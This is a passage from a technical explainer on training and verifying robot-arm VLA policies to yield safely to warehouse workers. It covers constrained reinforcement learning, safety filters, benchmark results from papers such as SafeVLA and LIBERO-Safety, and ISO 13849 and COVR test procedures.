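For the packing arm, a SARA shield that brakes along the VLA's path seems the best choice. It gives the strongest safety guarantee that still allows work beside a hand in the box, and it doesn't push the VLA into unfamiliar positions. Its main drawback is that it requires sensors that can locate the worker's hands, not just detect that somebody is in the area. Where the sensors can't do that, the arm has to keep a larger separation distance or move at a speed that is safe for any contact.

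Engineers can combine filters as long as the shield checks the final motion. Before that check, a learned critic or action checker can reject clumsy motions, and a barrier filter can make adjustments. If a barrier filter acted after the shield, it could steer the arm off the path the shield had verified, and the stored stop would no longer start from the arm's actual position.

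## Training a policy to yield

A safety filter can stop the packing arm short of a worker, but it can't make the VLA slow down early, start on another carton or wait for the right reason. The VLA has to learn those responses in training. Engineers can use reinforcement learning or imitation learning, but both give little weight to rare events, and people rarely step into the path of most robots.

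### One penalty for every collision

The simplest approach is to subtract $w$ points from the reward whenever a collision occurs. Suppose the arm earns one point per carton and works for an hour beside a busy aisle. The table shows its average score for three behaviors.

| Behaviour | Cartons | Collisions | Score at $w$ = 10 | Score at $w$ = 100 | Score at $w$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 100 | 0.5 | 95 | 50 | −400 |
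| Yields | 80 | 0.1 | 79 | 70 | −20 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training favours the behaviour that scores highest, and yielding scores highest only when the weight is between 50 and 800. With a weight of 10, the arm learns to ignore people, and with a weight of 1,000, it learns never to move.

An engineer could search for a weight in that range, but the numbers are different early in training, when the arm might pack only 2 cartons an hour and cause the same 0.5 collisions. Any weight above 4 then makes standing still the better choice, and the arm may never practise enough to learn to pack. A weight below 4 lets it start learning but later produces an arm that ignores people. Starting from a policy that can already pack, usually one trained by imitation, avoids most of this problem.

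The right weight also depends on how many people come past. On a night shift with a tenth of the people, both collision figures fall by a factor of ten. If the arm loses its 20 cartons mainly by slowing down beside the shelf, whether or not anyone is there, yielding scores higher than ignoring people only at weights above 500. Training on the night shift at a weight of 100, which worked by day, would then teach the arm to ignore people.

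### Keeping collisions within a budget

In constrained reinforcement learning, engineers set a limit on harm and let the algorithm find the weight. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the average total reward per episode under the policy $\pi$, $J_c$ is the average total cost, such as the number of collisions, and $d$ is the budget. Both totals usually multiply whatever happens at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so later events count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 300 counts only a twentieth as much as one at the start. Engineers should therefore also check the undiscounted number of collisions.

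The usual way to solve the problem is to combine both quantities in a Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as the penalty weight, and then adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\}.$$

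The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the arm exceeds its budget and falls while the arm is below it. Suppose the budget is 0.1 collisions an hour, the step size $\eta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ starts at zero. An arm that ignores people causes 0.5 collisions an hour, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.4 per round. It reaches 4 after ten rounds, which gives the arm some time to learn to pack. After just over 125 rounds it passes 50, and yielding becomes the better choice. Collisions then drop to 0.1 an hour and $\lambda$ stops rising.

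With a looser budget of 0.2, the multiplier doesn't settle. A yielding arm is under budget, so $\lambda$ falls below 50, the arm starts to ignore people again, and $\lambda$ climbs back. The optimal policy is a mixture of the two behaviours. An arm that ignores people in one hour out of four averages exactly 0.2 collisions and 85 cartons an hour, five cartons more than an arm that always yields. Under such a constraint, the optimal policy causes as much harm as the budget allows if that raises output.

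Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, enforces the budget within each policy update. It considers only policies that behave much like the current one, because its estimates of reward and cost are accurate only nearby. Among those, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost stays within the budget. If none does, it takes a step that reduces cost. CPO was an early way to train neural networks under such a constraint, but its updates need information about the curvature of the objective, which takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters. Lagrangian methods need only ordinary gradients and are easier to add to existing VLA training.

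### What an average budget permits

Suppose the robot packs one box per episode, and a person comes within reach of its arm in one episode out of 100. A policy that ignores people and hits every one of them averages 0.01 collisions per episode, which just meets a limit of 0.01. At 400 boxes a day, it would hit four people a day, and the constraint would still be recorded as satisfied in the training log.

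A smaller budget helps only in principle. To limit the arm to hitting one in 10,000 of the people it meets, the budget would have to be one collision in a million boxes. At that rate, the simulation would produce a collision only about once in a million episodes, so the multiplier would hardly ever receive a useful signal. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CBF-RL* that rare collisions also slow the policy's own learning, because training provides few examples of the consequences of unsafe actions.

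The remedies all change which cases enter the average. The table shows what each measure gives for the policy that hits everyone it meets.

| Measure | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|
| Average over all boxes | 0.01 |
| Average over the worst 5% of boxes | 0.2 |
| Average over the worst 1% of boxes | 1 |
| Average when half the training boxes include a person | 0.5 |
| Average over boxes with a person | 1 |

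Tail-risk measures such as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) average over only the worst episodes. They work well if the chosen tail is no larger than the share of episodes with people. If people appeared in one box out of 1,000, even the worst 1% would be mostly boxes with nobody nearby, and the measure would fall to 0.1.

Oversampling makes people appear far more often in training than they would at work. If half the episodes include a person, a budget of 0.01 collisions per episode allows the arm to hit at most 2% of those people. But the arm also learns that people are common. It may treat the space behind the shelf as occupied half the time, instead of 2% of the time, and slow down more than it should. Engineers can correct for this by giving episodes without people more weight in the reward, while leaving the cost unchanged.

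A per-state constraint removes the averaging over episodes because it requires the arm to stay safe from every state it might reach, including the rare ones with a hand in the box. A cap on the expected cost at each time step still averages over episodes. Only 1 in 100 boxes has anyone near it, so if the person could arrive at any of 200 steps, the average cost per step would be only 0.00005. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) mentions such caps among the methods that still permit failures in individual runs.

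### SafeVLA and its five hazards

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known use of a cost budget for a VLA. It took a policy that had learned by imitation in simulated homes and trained it further with a Lagrangian method on three tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and fetching one from another room. Training used 150,000 simulated indoor scenes and ran for 15 to 25 million steps. Each violation of a safety rule added one point to the cost.

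The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, a method that trains for task success alone, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts the costs from the reward.

| | FLaRe | FLaRe with penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find: success | 82.2% | 75.0% | 86.5% |
| Find: cost per episode | 12.4 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Pick up: success | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Pick up: cost per episode | 7.1 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Fetch: success | 60.5% | 45.0% | 63.7% |
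| Fetch: cost per episode | 43.4 | 18.2 | 8.1 |

Summed over the three tasks, SafeVLA's cost was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was slightly higher in each task. The penalty version shows that a single weight can fit several tasks badly, since it made the robot much less successful at fetching and no safer at picking up. Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed weights with their own method, and none that met the cost limit succeeded as often as the adaptive multiplier.

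The costs cover five hazards, none of which concerns people: getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that have left the camera's view, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking over precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Avoiding obstacles that have left the camera's view is closest to the case of the worker behind the shelf, since the robot must remember what it can no longer see. But the worker, unlike a cupboard, may have moved a metre since the robot last saw them.

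The budget was also far too generous to use around people. Zhang and colleagues set it at 20% of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3 violations per episode for the task of finding an object. That is a sensible target for a robot that bumps into furniture, but near workers the budget per encounter would have to be thousands of times smaller.

Two other results are more relevant to yielding. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with the same constraint but in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, its cost on the search task rose from 1.9 to 5.0. The simpler rooms may account for part of this, but the result suggests that a policy learns little from a cost term unless its training includes situations that trigger it. When the researchers gave the robots goals they couldn't reach, FLaRe's average cost was 71.7 and SafeVLA's was 2.2. SafeVLA often stopped moving after a while if it found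 no way forward, which is a good default for a robot that doesn't know what to do.

The policy stayed within its cost limit only under the training conditions. With new colours, lighting or materials, the cost of finding an object averaged about 2.9, above the limit of 2.3. A learned constraint can fail this way without warning because the finished policy does not track the cost.

### Successors to SafeVLA

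*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) replaces the average budget with a check on each state. It trains a safety critic, like those in learned filters, to predict whether the robot can stay safe starting from that state. If the critic predicts that it can, the training update optimizes only the task reward. Otherwise, the update optimizes only the predicted margin. A policy trained this way can't make up for a dangerous position by packing more cartons.

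Training the critic requires a safety score for each camera image, and labelling millions of images by hand would be impractical. Tayal and Nambi use a vision-language model to score each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it and how much room there is to manoeuvre. They then calibrate the total against a single label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

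The table gives their results. An episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation.

| Test | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost | ShieldVLA: success | ShieldVLA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.9 |
| SafeVLA's navigation task | 59% | 1.8 | 68% | 1.4 |
| SafeVLA's fetching task | 34% | 9.0 | 49% | 5.5 |
| Arm reaching past an upright cylinder | 34% | 13.4 | 45% | 3.5 |

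Tayal and Nambi kept the critic but turned its output into an ordinary penalty with an adaptive weight, to test whether the improvement came from the critic or from how training used it. In the cluttered room, success fell from 54% to 33% and cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8. Separating the two goals therefore mainly improved task success.

The choice of scoring questions involves a similar trade-off between caution and success. When the critic learned only from whether the robot had hit something, the arm's cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2, but its success rate dropped from 45% to 25%. Tayal and Nambi count this as a failure of the simpler signal, though the more cautious arm might be the better choice beside a worker.

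The obstacles in these tests were furniture and a cylinder. A question about the nearest obstacle does not distinguish a worker standing still from a pillar of the same size, so the critic would have to learn from moving people in the simulation that a worker needs more room. ShieldVLA also runs without a filter after training. *VLSA* (2025) objects to relying on reinforcement learning alone, because this makes safety a soft objective and nothing enforces a limit while the robot is working. The objection seems right for any robot near people, and it applies to both ShieldVLA and SafeVLA.

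Two other papers extend this approach. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA under a cost constraint, using a video model that predicts the camera images and the cost that would result from each action. Such a model could let the arm learn from simulated collisions that would be unsafe to stage, provided that it predicts people realistically. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) leaves SafeVLA's parameters unchanged but alters how the robot selects among candidate actions, checking whether each is predicted to be safe and to keep the task feasible. Like ShieldVLA, it counts a success only when there are no violations, which is a better measure for yielding than average cost.

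### Training with the filter switched on

A robot that will work with a safety filter can also train with one. The filter checks every action in the simulation, and the policy learns from the results of the actions the filter allows or substitutes. If the packing arm heads for a worker's hand and the filter stops it for two seconds, the arm loses packing time, so it learns to take another route even if its reward includes no penalty for collisions. Thumm and Althoff's shielded policy learned to go around a person standing in its path in this way.

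Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect safety filter does not prevent training from eventually matching the best safe policy. A perfect filter passes every action from which the robot can still stay safe and replaces every other action with a safe one. It doesn't change how a safe policy behaves, so the best safe policy is still available. Every other policy becomes safe once the filter has corrected it, so none can score higher than the best safe one. An algorithm that finds the best policy in the filtered simulation has therefore also found the best safe policy. In their experiments on standard simulated tasks, the filter prevented every safety violation during training, and the final policies did at least as well as unfiltered ones.

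The theorem's assumptions do not all hold in a warehouse. Real filters reject many safe actions because they must allow for sudden lunges by workers and small sensor errors. The trained policy can then be only as good as the best one the filter permits, and a shield that forbids all contact permits much less than the SARA shield. The proof also requires the robot's surroundings to follow fixed rules, but workers change how they move as they get used to the arm.

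A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, measured this effect in a game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3.0 m field. Each robot tried to reach the other's end first, and lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy with that filter active. They compared this policy with four other methods, each tested with and without the same filter added after training.

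| Training method | Wins, no filter | Games without violation, no filter | Wins, filter | Games without violation, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter active throughout | – | – | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

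Adding the filter after training made the other policies about as safe as the one trained with it, but hardly better at the game. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, some of them played much worse with the filter. The win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0% for the policy whose training episodes had ended at each violation. Wu and colleagues explain that the policies trained without a filter had never learned to "cooperate with the filter". They kept proposing actions that the filter replaced, and the replacements made them play worse.

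A real robot also played ten rounds in each role against a person. The policy trained with the filter achieved its goal in 70% of rounds and avoided violations in 80% of rounds as attacker and 90% as defender. The CPO policy committed a violation in every round as attacker. As defender it committed none, but it never held off the attacker.

These robots learned to feint past a person, which is nearly the opposite of yielding, and two violations in ten rounds would be unacceptable in a warehouse. The relevant finding for the packing arm is that a filter interrupts a policy less if the policy has trained with it. Retraining isn't always necessary, though. Chuang and colleagues trained their correction network on top of a finished policy, and the share of goals the robot hand reached fell only from 95.2% to 91.5%.

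### When the policy depends on its filter

The policy may learn to rely on the filter. If the filter always brakes in time and braking barely lowers the reward, training will not teach the policy to slow the arm itself. The policy can then send the arm toward the worker's hand at full speed in every cycle until the filter stops it. The worker has to put up with an arm that repeatedly rushes up and halts, and if the filter fails, the policy will not slow the arm.

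Yang and colleagues tested a remedy in CBF-RL. They kept a barrier filter active during training and rewarded the policy for proposing actions that already satisfied the filter's condition. A simple version of this reward would subtract points in proportion to the size of each correction. If the policy proposes moving the arm at 1.0 m/s and the filter cuts this to 0.8 m/s, the policy loses points for the 0.2 m/s difference, so it learns to propose 0.8 m/s.

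In Yang and colleagues' navigation tests, a policy trained with only the filter became much worse when they removed it, while a policy also trained with the reward still performed well. A humanoid robot trained with both avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter running. They wanted the robot to work without a filter because humanoids have little spare computing power and noisy estimates of their own position.

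For the packing arm, the reward is worth adding, but engineers should keep the filter because the arm has enough computing power to run a check every few milliseconds and the filter's guarantee doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. Engineers could also switch the filter off in some simulated episodes, where a collision hurts nobody, so that the policy learns to get out of states the filter would normally prevent. They should retrain or at least retest the policy whenever they change the filter, because a stricter filter will reject actions that the policy learned to use when the old filter allowed them.

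### Demonstrations without surprises

Most VLAs learn mainly from demonstrations, so an obvious idea is to demonstrate only safe behaviour. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 19,664 demonstrations, across 40 tasks, of a simulated arm working without a collision. A person specified only a few key positions for each task, such as where to grasp a bowl, and a motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene computed collision-free paths between them. People then screened the results.

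Cui and colleagues trained eight VLAs on the demonstrations and tested them in several task suites. In the human interaction suite, the arm works with a simulated person. At the second level, the person and the objects shift position, and at the third, the instructions use new wording. In the hand avoidance suite, the arm must get past a hand that is holding something. The hand is still at the first level, moves at the second, and takes an unfamiliar pose with an unfamiliar object at the third. A run counts as a success only if the arm finishes the task without violating a safety rule.

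| Model | Interaction, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Hand avoidance, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 74.7% | 85.3% | 73.3% | 50.7% | 54.7% | 50.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 69.3% | 80.7% | 68.0% | 50.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68.0% | 80.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% | 50.7% | 42.7% |
| VLA-JEPA | 81.3% | 83.3% | 59.3% | 44.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
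| UniVLA | 46.7% | 44.0% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 30.0% | 19.3% |
| π0 | 26.0% | 30.0% | 20.7% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| OpenVLA | 4.0% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 20.7% | 0.0% |

The best models worked fairly well with a person but succeeded in only about half the runs that required them to get past a hand. Many of the failures were harmless. At the hardest level of hand avoidance, π0.5 collided in 10.0% of runs and failed without a collision in almost 39%. Among failed runs overall, Cui and colleagues saw arms that stopped too readily, swung back and forth, or carefully picked up the wrong object. The planner that had produced the demonstrations succeeded in 87% of runs and never collided, so the models had learned only part of what it demonstrated.

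More demonstrations of the same kind may not help much. With 50 demonstrations per task instead of 500, π0.5 collided in 12.7% of runs at this level. If both rates come from 150 runs, as the test procedure implies, the policy trained on ten times as much data had only about four fewer collisions, a difference that could be due to chance.

Seven of the eight models did at least as well with a moving hand as with a still one, although the levels use different tasks and so aren't strictly comparable. The hands in these simulations move at a steady pace, back and forth along a line or around a circle. None of them suddenly reaches for the gripper, so a policy can succeed at the moving-hand level without reacting to anything unexpected.

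The demonstrations contain no such reactions either, because the planner knew the scene in advance and its paths avoid the hand from the start. The recordings show how to go around a hand but never how to interrupt a movement because a hand has appeared. If a worker reaches in and leaves the gripper 5 cm from their fingers, the arm is in a position that no demonstration passed through. Cui and colleagues list the lack of unsafe examples among the limits of their data.

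The demonstrations are still useful. When Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles from one suite, π0.5 took the direct path to its target instead of repeating the detours it had seen, so it had evidently learned to respond to obstacles in view. But it had no chance to learn to stop, wait and start again.

Adding a few interruptions to the demonstrations probably won't teach an arm to yield. Suppose one in 100 demonstrations, each 20 seconds long, includes a worker who reaches in, and the demonstrator takes one second to react. Reactions then make up only 0.05% of the recorded time, so a network can get them completely wrong and still have a very low average error. Engineers should therefore interrupt demonstrators often and unpredictably, and give the reactions extra weight in training. They should also record how the demonstrator resumes work, or the arm may learn to stop and never continue.

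### Making simulated people

An untrained robot arm should not practise on real workers, so reinforcement learning has to use simulated people. Cui and colleagues built simulated hands with MANO, a mathematical model of the hand's shape and joints, and placed objects in them with GrabNet, a neural network that generates grasps. This produced 462 combinations of hand and object. The simulator detects contact and measures how hard the gripper presses on a hand, so the cost function could reflect force as well as the number of touches.

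The movement is harder to get right than the shape. Engineers can produce it in four main ways, and the arm learns something slightly different about people from each.

| Source of movement | What the arm may wrongly learn |
|---|---|
| Script, such as a straight line or a circle | People move at a steady pace and never change their minds |
| Replay of recorded people | People never react to the arm |
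| Model trained on recordings | People behave as they did where the recordings were made |
| Opponent trained to cause collisions | Every person is trying to get hit |

Replayed recordings contain natural hesitations and reaches, but the recorded worker walks straight through the arm if it is in the way. Simulated workers that react to the arm avoid this problem. But if they always step aside in time, pushing forward clears the arm's path without penalty, so training rewards the policy for making people yield. Simulated workers should sometimes fail to notice the arm because they are looking away or carrying something that blocks their view.

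An opponent that seeks collisions will find gaps in the arm's behaviour that recordings would almost never expose. Wu and colleagues used such an opponent to train their filter. In about a third of the simulations, they paired policies with earlier versions of their opponents so that the policies wouldn't adapt to a single style. For the packing arm, the opponent needs realistic limits on speed, acceleration and reach. Without them, no position near a person is safe, and the arm learns never to move.

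A reasonable mixture would use recorded movements for most encounters, reactive workers with varying attention for some, and a limited opponent for the rest. But Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can't fully capture how unpredictable people are.

### Training a response to uncertainty

Reinforcement learning can train an arm to be careful when it is uncertain, even without giving it an estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose the arm loses 1 point for pausing and 20 for lowering a carton onto a hand. Pausing is then better on average whenever the chance of a hand is above 5%. The arm never computes that chance, but if a hand is under the carton in 8 out of 100 situations that look the same on camera, it scores higher by pausing in all of them, and training leads it to do so.

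This works only if the simulation hides from the policy what the cameras would not show. The worker behind the shelf must be absent from the images but still able to step out and collide with the arm. If an engineer gives the policy the exact position of every simulated person, it learns faster but has no uncertainty about where people are, and so no reason to slow down beside the shelf.

A more direct method gives the policy a measure of its own uncertainty as an extra input. Several networks could each predict where the worker's hand will be, and the policy would receive the spread of their predictions. If engineers blur or darken some of the training images, the predictions will tend to spread out in the same episodes where collisions are more likely, and the policy can learn to slow down when they do. The spread of a VLA's own action probabilities is a poorer measure. If half the demonstrators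 went past a box on the left and half on the right, the policy will split its probability between the two sides even though both are safe.

Imitation alone doesn't seem to produce this kind of caution. Cui and colleagues tested π0.5 on a suite of tabletop tasks with obstacles, then again with noisy images and with objects in new positions. The new positions raised its collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%, but the arm took only 2% longer to finish its tasks. With noisy images, it took 1% longer. The demonstrations didn't teach it to slow down when its view was poor, because the planner that produced them always had full information about the scene.

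ShieldVLA's results are mixed. With both new colours and new lighting, its cost in the navigation task fell from 1.44 to 0.77, while SafeVLA's rose from 1.82 to 3.27. In the cluttered room, however, the same changes raised ShieldVLA's cost from 6.9 to 10.7. Tayal and Nambi attribute the improvement in navigation to the critic, which becomes more pessimistic about unfamiliar images and so steers the robot towards recovery earlier. But they also say that the critic guides the policy only during training, so this can't be the whole explanation. The policy may have become more cautious in general, but it doesn't reliably become more careful when its images are less familiar.

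Any learned measure of uncertainty is less reliable on out-of-distribution inputs, because the network that produces it is less accurate there. Several networks trained on the same images can all make the same mistake. A trained response to uncertainty can make the packing arm slow down earlier and more smoothly, but the speed limit near a worker must still hold when the controller makes a mistake and its estimated uncertainty is low.

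## How yielding can be verified

Training can make the packing arm yield earlier and more smoothly, but before the arm starts work, the builder must also show that it will yield. This means showing that three claims are true: the software commands a slowdown or stop whenever one is needed according to its model of the arm and the worker; the model matches the real arm and real workers; and the sensors, electronics and brakes fail rarely enough. Each claim needs its own evidence because any one can be false while the other two are true.

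| Claim | Evidence | How it could be false for the packing arm |
|---|---|---|
| The software yields whenever its model requires it | Mathematical proof, and a check that the code matches the proof | A coding error leaves the forearm out of the collision check |
| The model matches the arm and the people | Conformance testing | A full carton lengthens braking from 0.3 s to 0.5 s |
| The equipment fails rarely enough | Functional safety assessment | A relay contact welds shut and the motors keep their power |

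### What proofs and conformance tests establish

The proof for Thumm and Althoff's shield holds for any action the policy outputs, so it covers far more situations than anyone could test. But the proof is about distances, speeds and braking times in a model. Nobody can prove in the same way that a VLA stops whenever a person appears in its camera image, because no formula defines which images contain a person.

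In conformance testing, engineers record the real system and check that every recording stays within the model's bounds. If the model bounds the arm's stopping time from 1.0 m/s at 0.30 s, a single stop of 0.34 s shows that the bound is too low. The builder then has to raise it, which adds about 8 cm to the separation distance.

When every recorded stop stays within the model's bound, the conclusion is only statistical. After 59 randomly chosen stops without a violation, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of stops would exceed the bound. Engineers can do better than random sampling because they know what makes braking worse, and can test a fully extended arm with the heaviest carton and warm brakes.

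The model's limit on human speed is harder to test. Recordings of 50 workers who never exceeded 1.6 m/s are weak evidence of how fast another worker will move when a carton falls, so the limit is partly a convention.

### What performance level d covers

ISO 13849, the standard that defines performance levels, counts a failure as dangerous if the safety function can no longer protect anyone, even if nobody is nearby. Level d requires an average of fewer than one such failure per million hours, which is 114 years of continuous running for one robot or six weeks for 1,000 robots. Most of these failures would injure nobody, because a self-test or an operator would notice the failure before anyone came within reach.

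Engineers calculate the rate from the parts. If a single chain of sensor, logic and relay fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, its rate is 1.1 failures per million hours, slightly above the limit for level d. Builders therefore often use two channels, either of which can stop the arm. If each fails dangerously once in 30 years and a self-test finds a dead channel within an hour, the two will almost never fail independently within the same hour. But if 2% of failures disable both channels at once, for example through a power surge, the function fails about 0.08 times per million hours, nearly always from such a shared cause.

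The standard also requires builders to use reviews and tests during development to guard against design and software errors, which failure rates for parts cannot account for.

A learned detector can miss a crouching worker even when the camera, processor and program all work as built, so engineers can't calculate its miss rate from the failure rates of the parts and have to measure it. If workers approach the arm ten times an hour, level d allows at most one dangerous miss in ten million approaches.

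A safety function includes everything from the sensor to the brakes. If a detector that misses one approach in 10,000 feeds a performance level d controller, and people approach about ten times an hour, the arm will fail to respond about once every 1,000 hours. That is a thousand times the failure rate level d allows. The controller still meets level d, but that rating covers only what happens after the detector reports someone.

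### Three million clean hours

Could a builder simply run the robot and count failures? If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours, a builder needs 3 million hours of operation without one. A fleet of 100 robots would take about 3.4 years running continuously, or 15 years on a single shift of 2,000 hours a year. One failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

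To have a good chance of passing, the robot also has to fail much less often than the limit allows. Even at a tenth of the level d limit, it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3 million hours.

Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours with its Digit humanoids, according to Claims Journal. Even with no dangerous failures in that time, the upper bound on the rate of such failures would be 46 per million hours. The earlier Digits also had to work behind physical barriers, so they had hardly any occasion to yield to a person.

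The calculation has several premises that a warehouse can easily violate:

- The failure rate stays constant, although brakes wear and lenses get dirty.
- The test hours contain the same mix of people and situations as later use. A robot tested on a quiet night shift may fail far more often by day.
- Somebody notices every dangerous failure. If the arm fails to detect a worker who happens to walk clear, the log may show a clean hour.
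- The hours are independent. If 100 robots share one network and one building, they can all run for years without meeting a worker in a long raincoat, whom they would all miss.
- The robot stays the same.

A software update violates the last premise, because a retrained network can behave differently in any situation. Strictly, the count for the new version starts at zero. With monthly updates, 100 robots collect only 73,000 hours per version, which gives a bound of 41 failures per million hours. Collecting 3 million hours before the next update would take more than 4,100 robots.

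Engineers can reuse some of the old evidence by running the new network on stored sensor data from past encounters. If it detects every person the old version detected, that supports trusting its perception, but the recordings can't show how people would have reacted to the new version's movements. Operating hours logged for a separate safety function still count if its hardware and software are unchanged and the new policy stays within the speeds, loads and postures for which engineers tested the stop.

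### Measuring the gap after a stop

COVR, a European project on robots in shared spaces, has published step-by-step tests for the distance rule. In *Maintain safe distance*, a protocol for robot arms, an engineer fixes a measuring wire to the point on the arm that moves fastest and comes closest to where a person would enter. The arm warms up for an hour and runs its final program. At a chosen point on the path, a small actuator triggers the safety sensor, and the wire records how far the arm travels before it stops and how long that takes.

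Nobody can tell beforehand where on the path a stop would be worst, so the engineer starts with widely spaced trigger points, finds the critical stretch, and then tests it with points closer together. The protocol recommends repeating each test ten times.

The engineer then calculates the minimum distance from the stopped arm at which the person must enter. In one of COVR's example runs, the stop took 0.49 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.78 m in that time, and another 0.25 m allows for intrusion and position error. The arm stopped 0.81 m along the measuring line, so the person had to enter at 1.84 m or further. The person entered at 1.85 m, and the run passed. Another run, in which the stop took 0.53 s, failed by about 5 cm.

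This test measures only the robot. COVR's protocol for 3D sensors adds a moving dummy on a wheeled platform. The dummy and the arm move toward each other, and the dummy must keep its speed until the arm stops. An overhead camera films both against a grid of dots on the floor, recording at least 100 frames a second. The tester counts the dots between the dummy and the arm in the first frame after the arm has stopped.

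By then the dummy's walk and the arm's braking have used up their share of the separation distance. The remaining gap must exceed the sum of the allowances for intrusion and for errors in the two positions, which is 0.40 m in COVR's example and would be 0.26 m for the packing arm. The tester also has to correct the measured gap for height. With a camera 3 m up and both objects 1 m above the floor, a gap of 0.40 m appears to cover 0.60 m of the grid, so a tester who relied on the uncorrected count would pass an arm that had stopped much too late.

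COVR requires all ten test runs to pass. In its example with the dummy at 1.6 m/s and the robot at 1.2 m/s, the gap ranged from 0.35 m to 0.51 m across ten runs, and four of them failed. Two stops of 0.47 s left different gaps, 0.41 m and 0.38 m, because testers can't repeat the dummy's speed and timing exactly. With both moving at 0.2 m/s, all ten runs passed. COVR tells the user to write any limit the tests reveal, such as a maximum robot speed, into the risk assessment.

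Ten passes are good evidence that the distance calculation is about right, but weak evidence of reliability. They show only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 26% of such runs would fail. A system that leaves too small a gap in one run out of ten would still pass all ten runs about 35% of the time.

A learned policy makes these protocols harder to apply. The wire test needs a path that the robot repeats, but a VLA may move the robot differently each time. For robots without safety-rated speed monitoring, COVR requires testing at maximum speed, which is a sensible starting point here. The tester should also use the heaviest load and the postures with the longest stops. COVR requires a new validation after any change to the robot program, because the program often includes the safety settings. For the packing arm, the builder should keep those settings outside the VLA so that retraining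 can't alter them.

### Tests for late, missing and needless yielding

The COVR tests show whether the arm stops far enough away once its safety system has responded, but not whether the learned policy yields early or stops for no reason. Three further tests could check both for the packing arm.

| Fault | What to stage | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Late yielding | A dummy comes out from behind the shelf at random moments | Delay before the arm slows, and the final gap |
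| Failure to yield | Dummies crouch, face away or stand partly behind cartons | How often each layer fails to respond |
| Needless yielding | Trolleys roll past, coats hang nearby, people pass at a safe distance | Stops per hour and packing time lost |

The tester should report the longest delay in yielding rather than the average. A VLA that executes one-second action chunks in full will respond after about half a second on average, but after a full second if the dummy appears just after the camera frame on which a chunk is based. The tester should time some runs to hit that moment. The log should also show whether the policy or the scanner stopped the arm. Otherwise, a policy that never yields could pass every run because the scanner stops the arm each time.

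The failure test should check each layer with the others switched off, using dummies only. If a layer responds in all of 300 approaches, its failure rate in such approaches is probably below 1%. Two layers may still fail in the same situation. For example, a crouching worker may be below the scanner's beam and also in a posture that was rare in the learned detector's training data. Multiplying the two failure rates therefore doesn't show that both layers fail together less than once in 10,000 approaches. Testers should also test each layer on every case in which the other fails.

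An arm that never moves passes both of these tests, so they should be accompanied by a test for needless yielding. This test should judge the arm by what its sensors could detect, not by whether somebody was actually there. When the edge of the shelf is 0.80 m away, the separation rule allows 0.57 m/s. An arm moving at that speed isn't yielding needlessly, even if nobody is behind the shelf, but one moving at 0.20 m/s is. Needless stops are also a safety problem because, as DGUV warns, they tempt people to bypass the system.

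The builder should set the limits for all three tests in advance and withhold the test cases from the team that trains the policy. If the team trains the policy on the same crouching dummy used in the test, a pass will show only that the policy recognises that dummy.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can stage collisions that nobody may stage with real people, and it records exactly what touched what. TouchSafeBench uses simulation to score contact warnings, and LIBERO-Safety uses it to test robot arms near human hands in hundreds of grasps.

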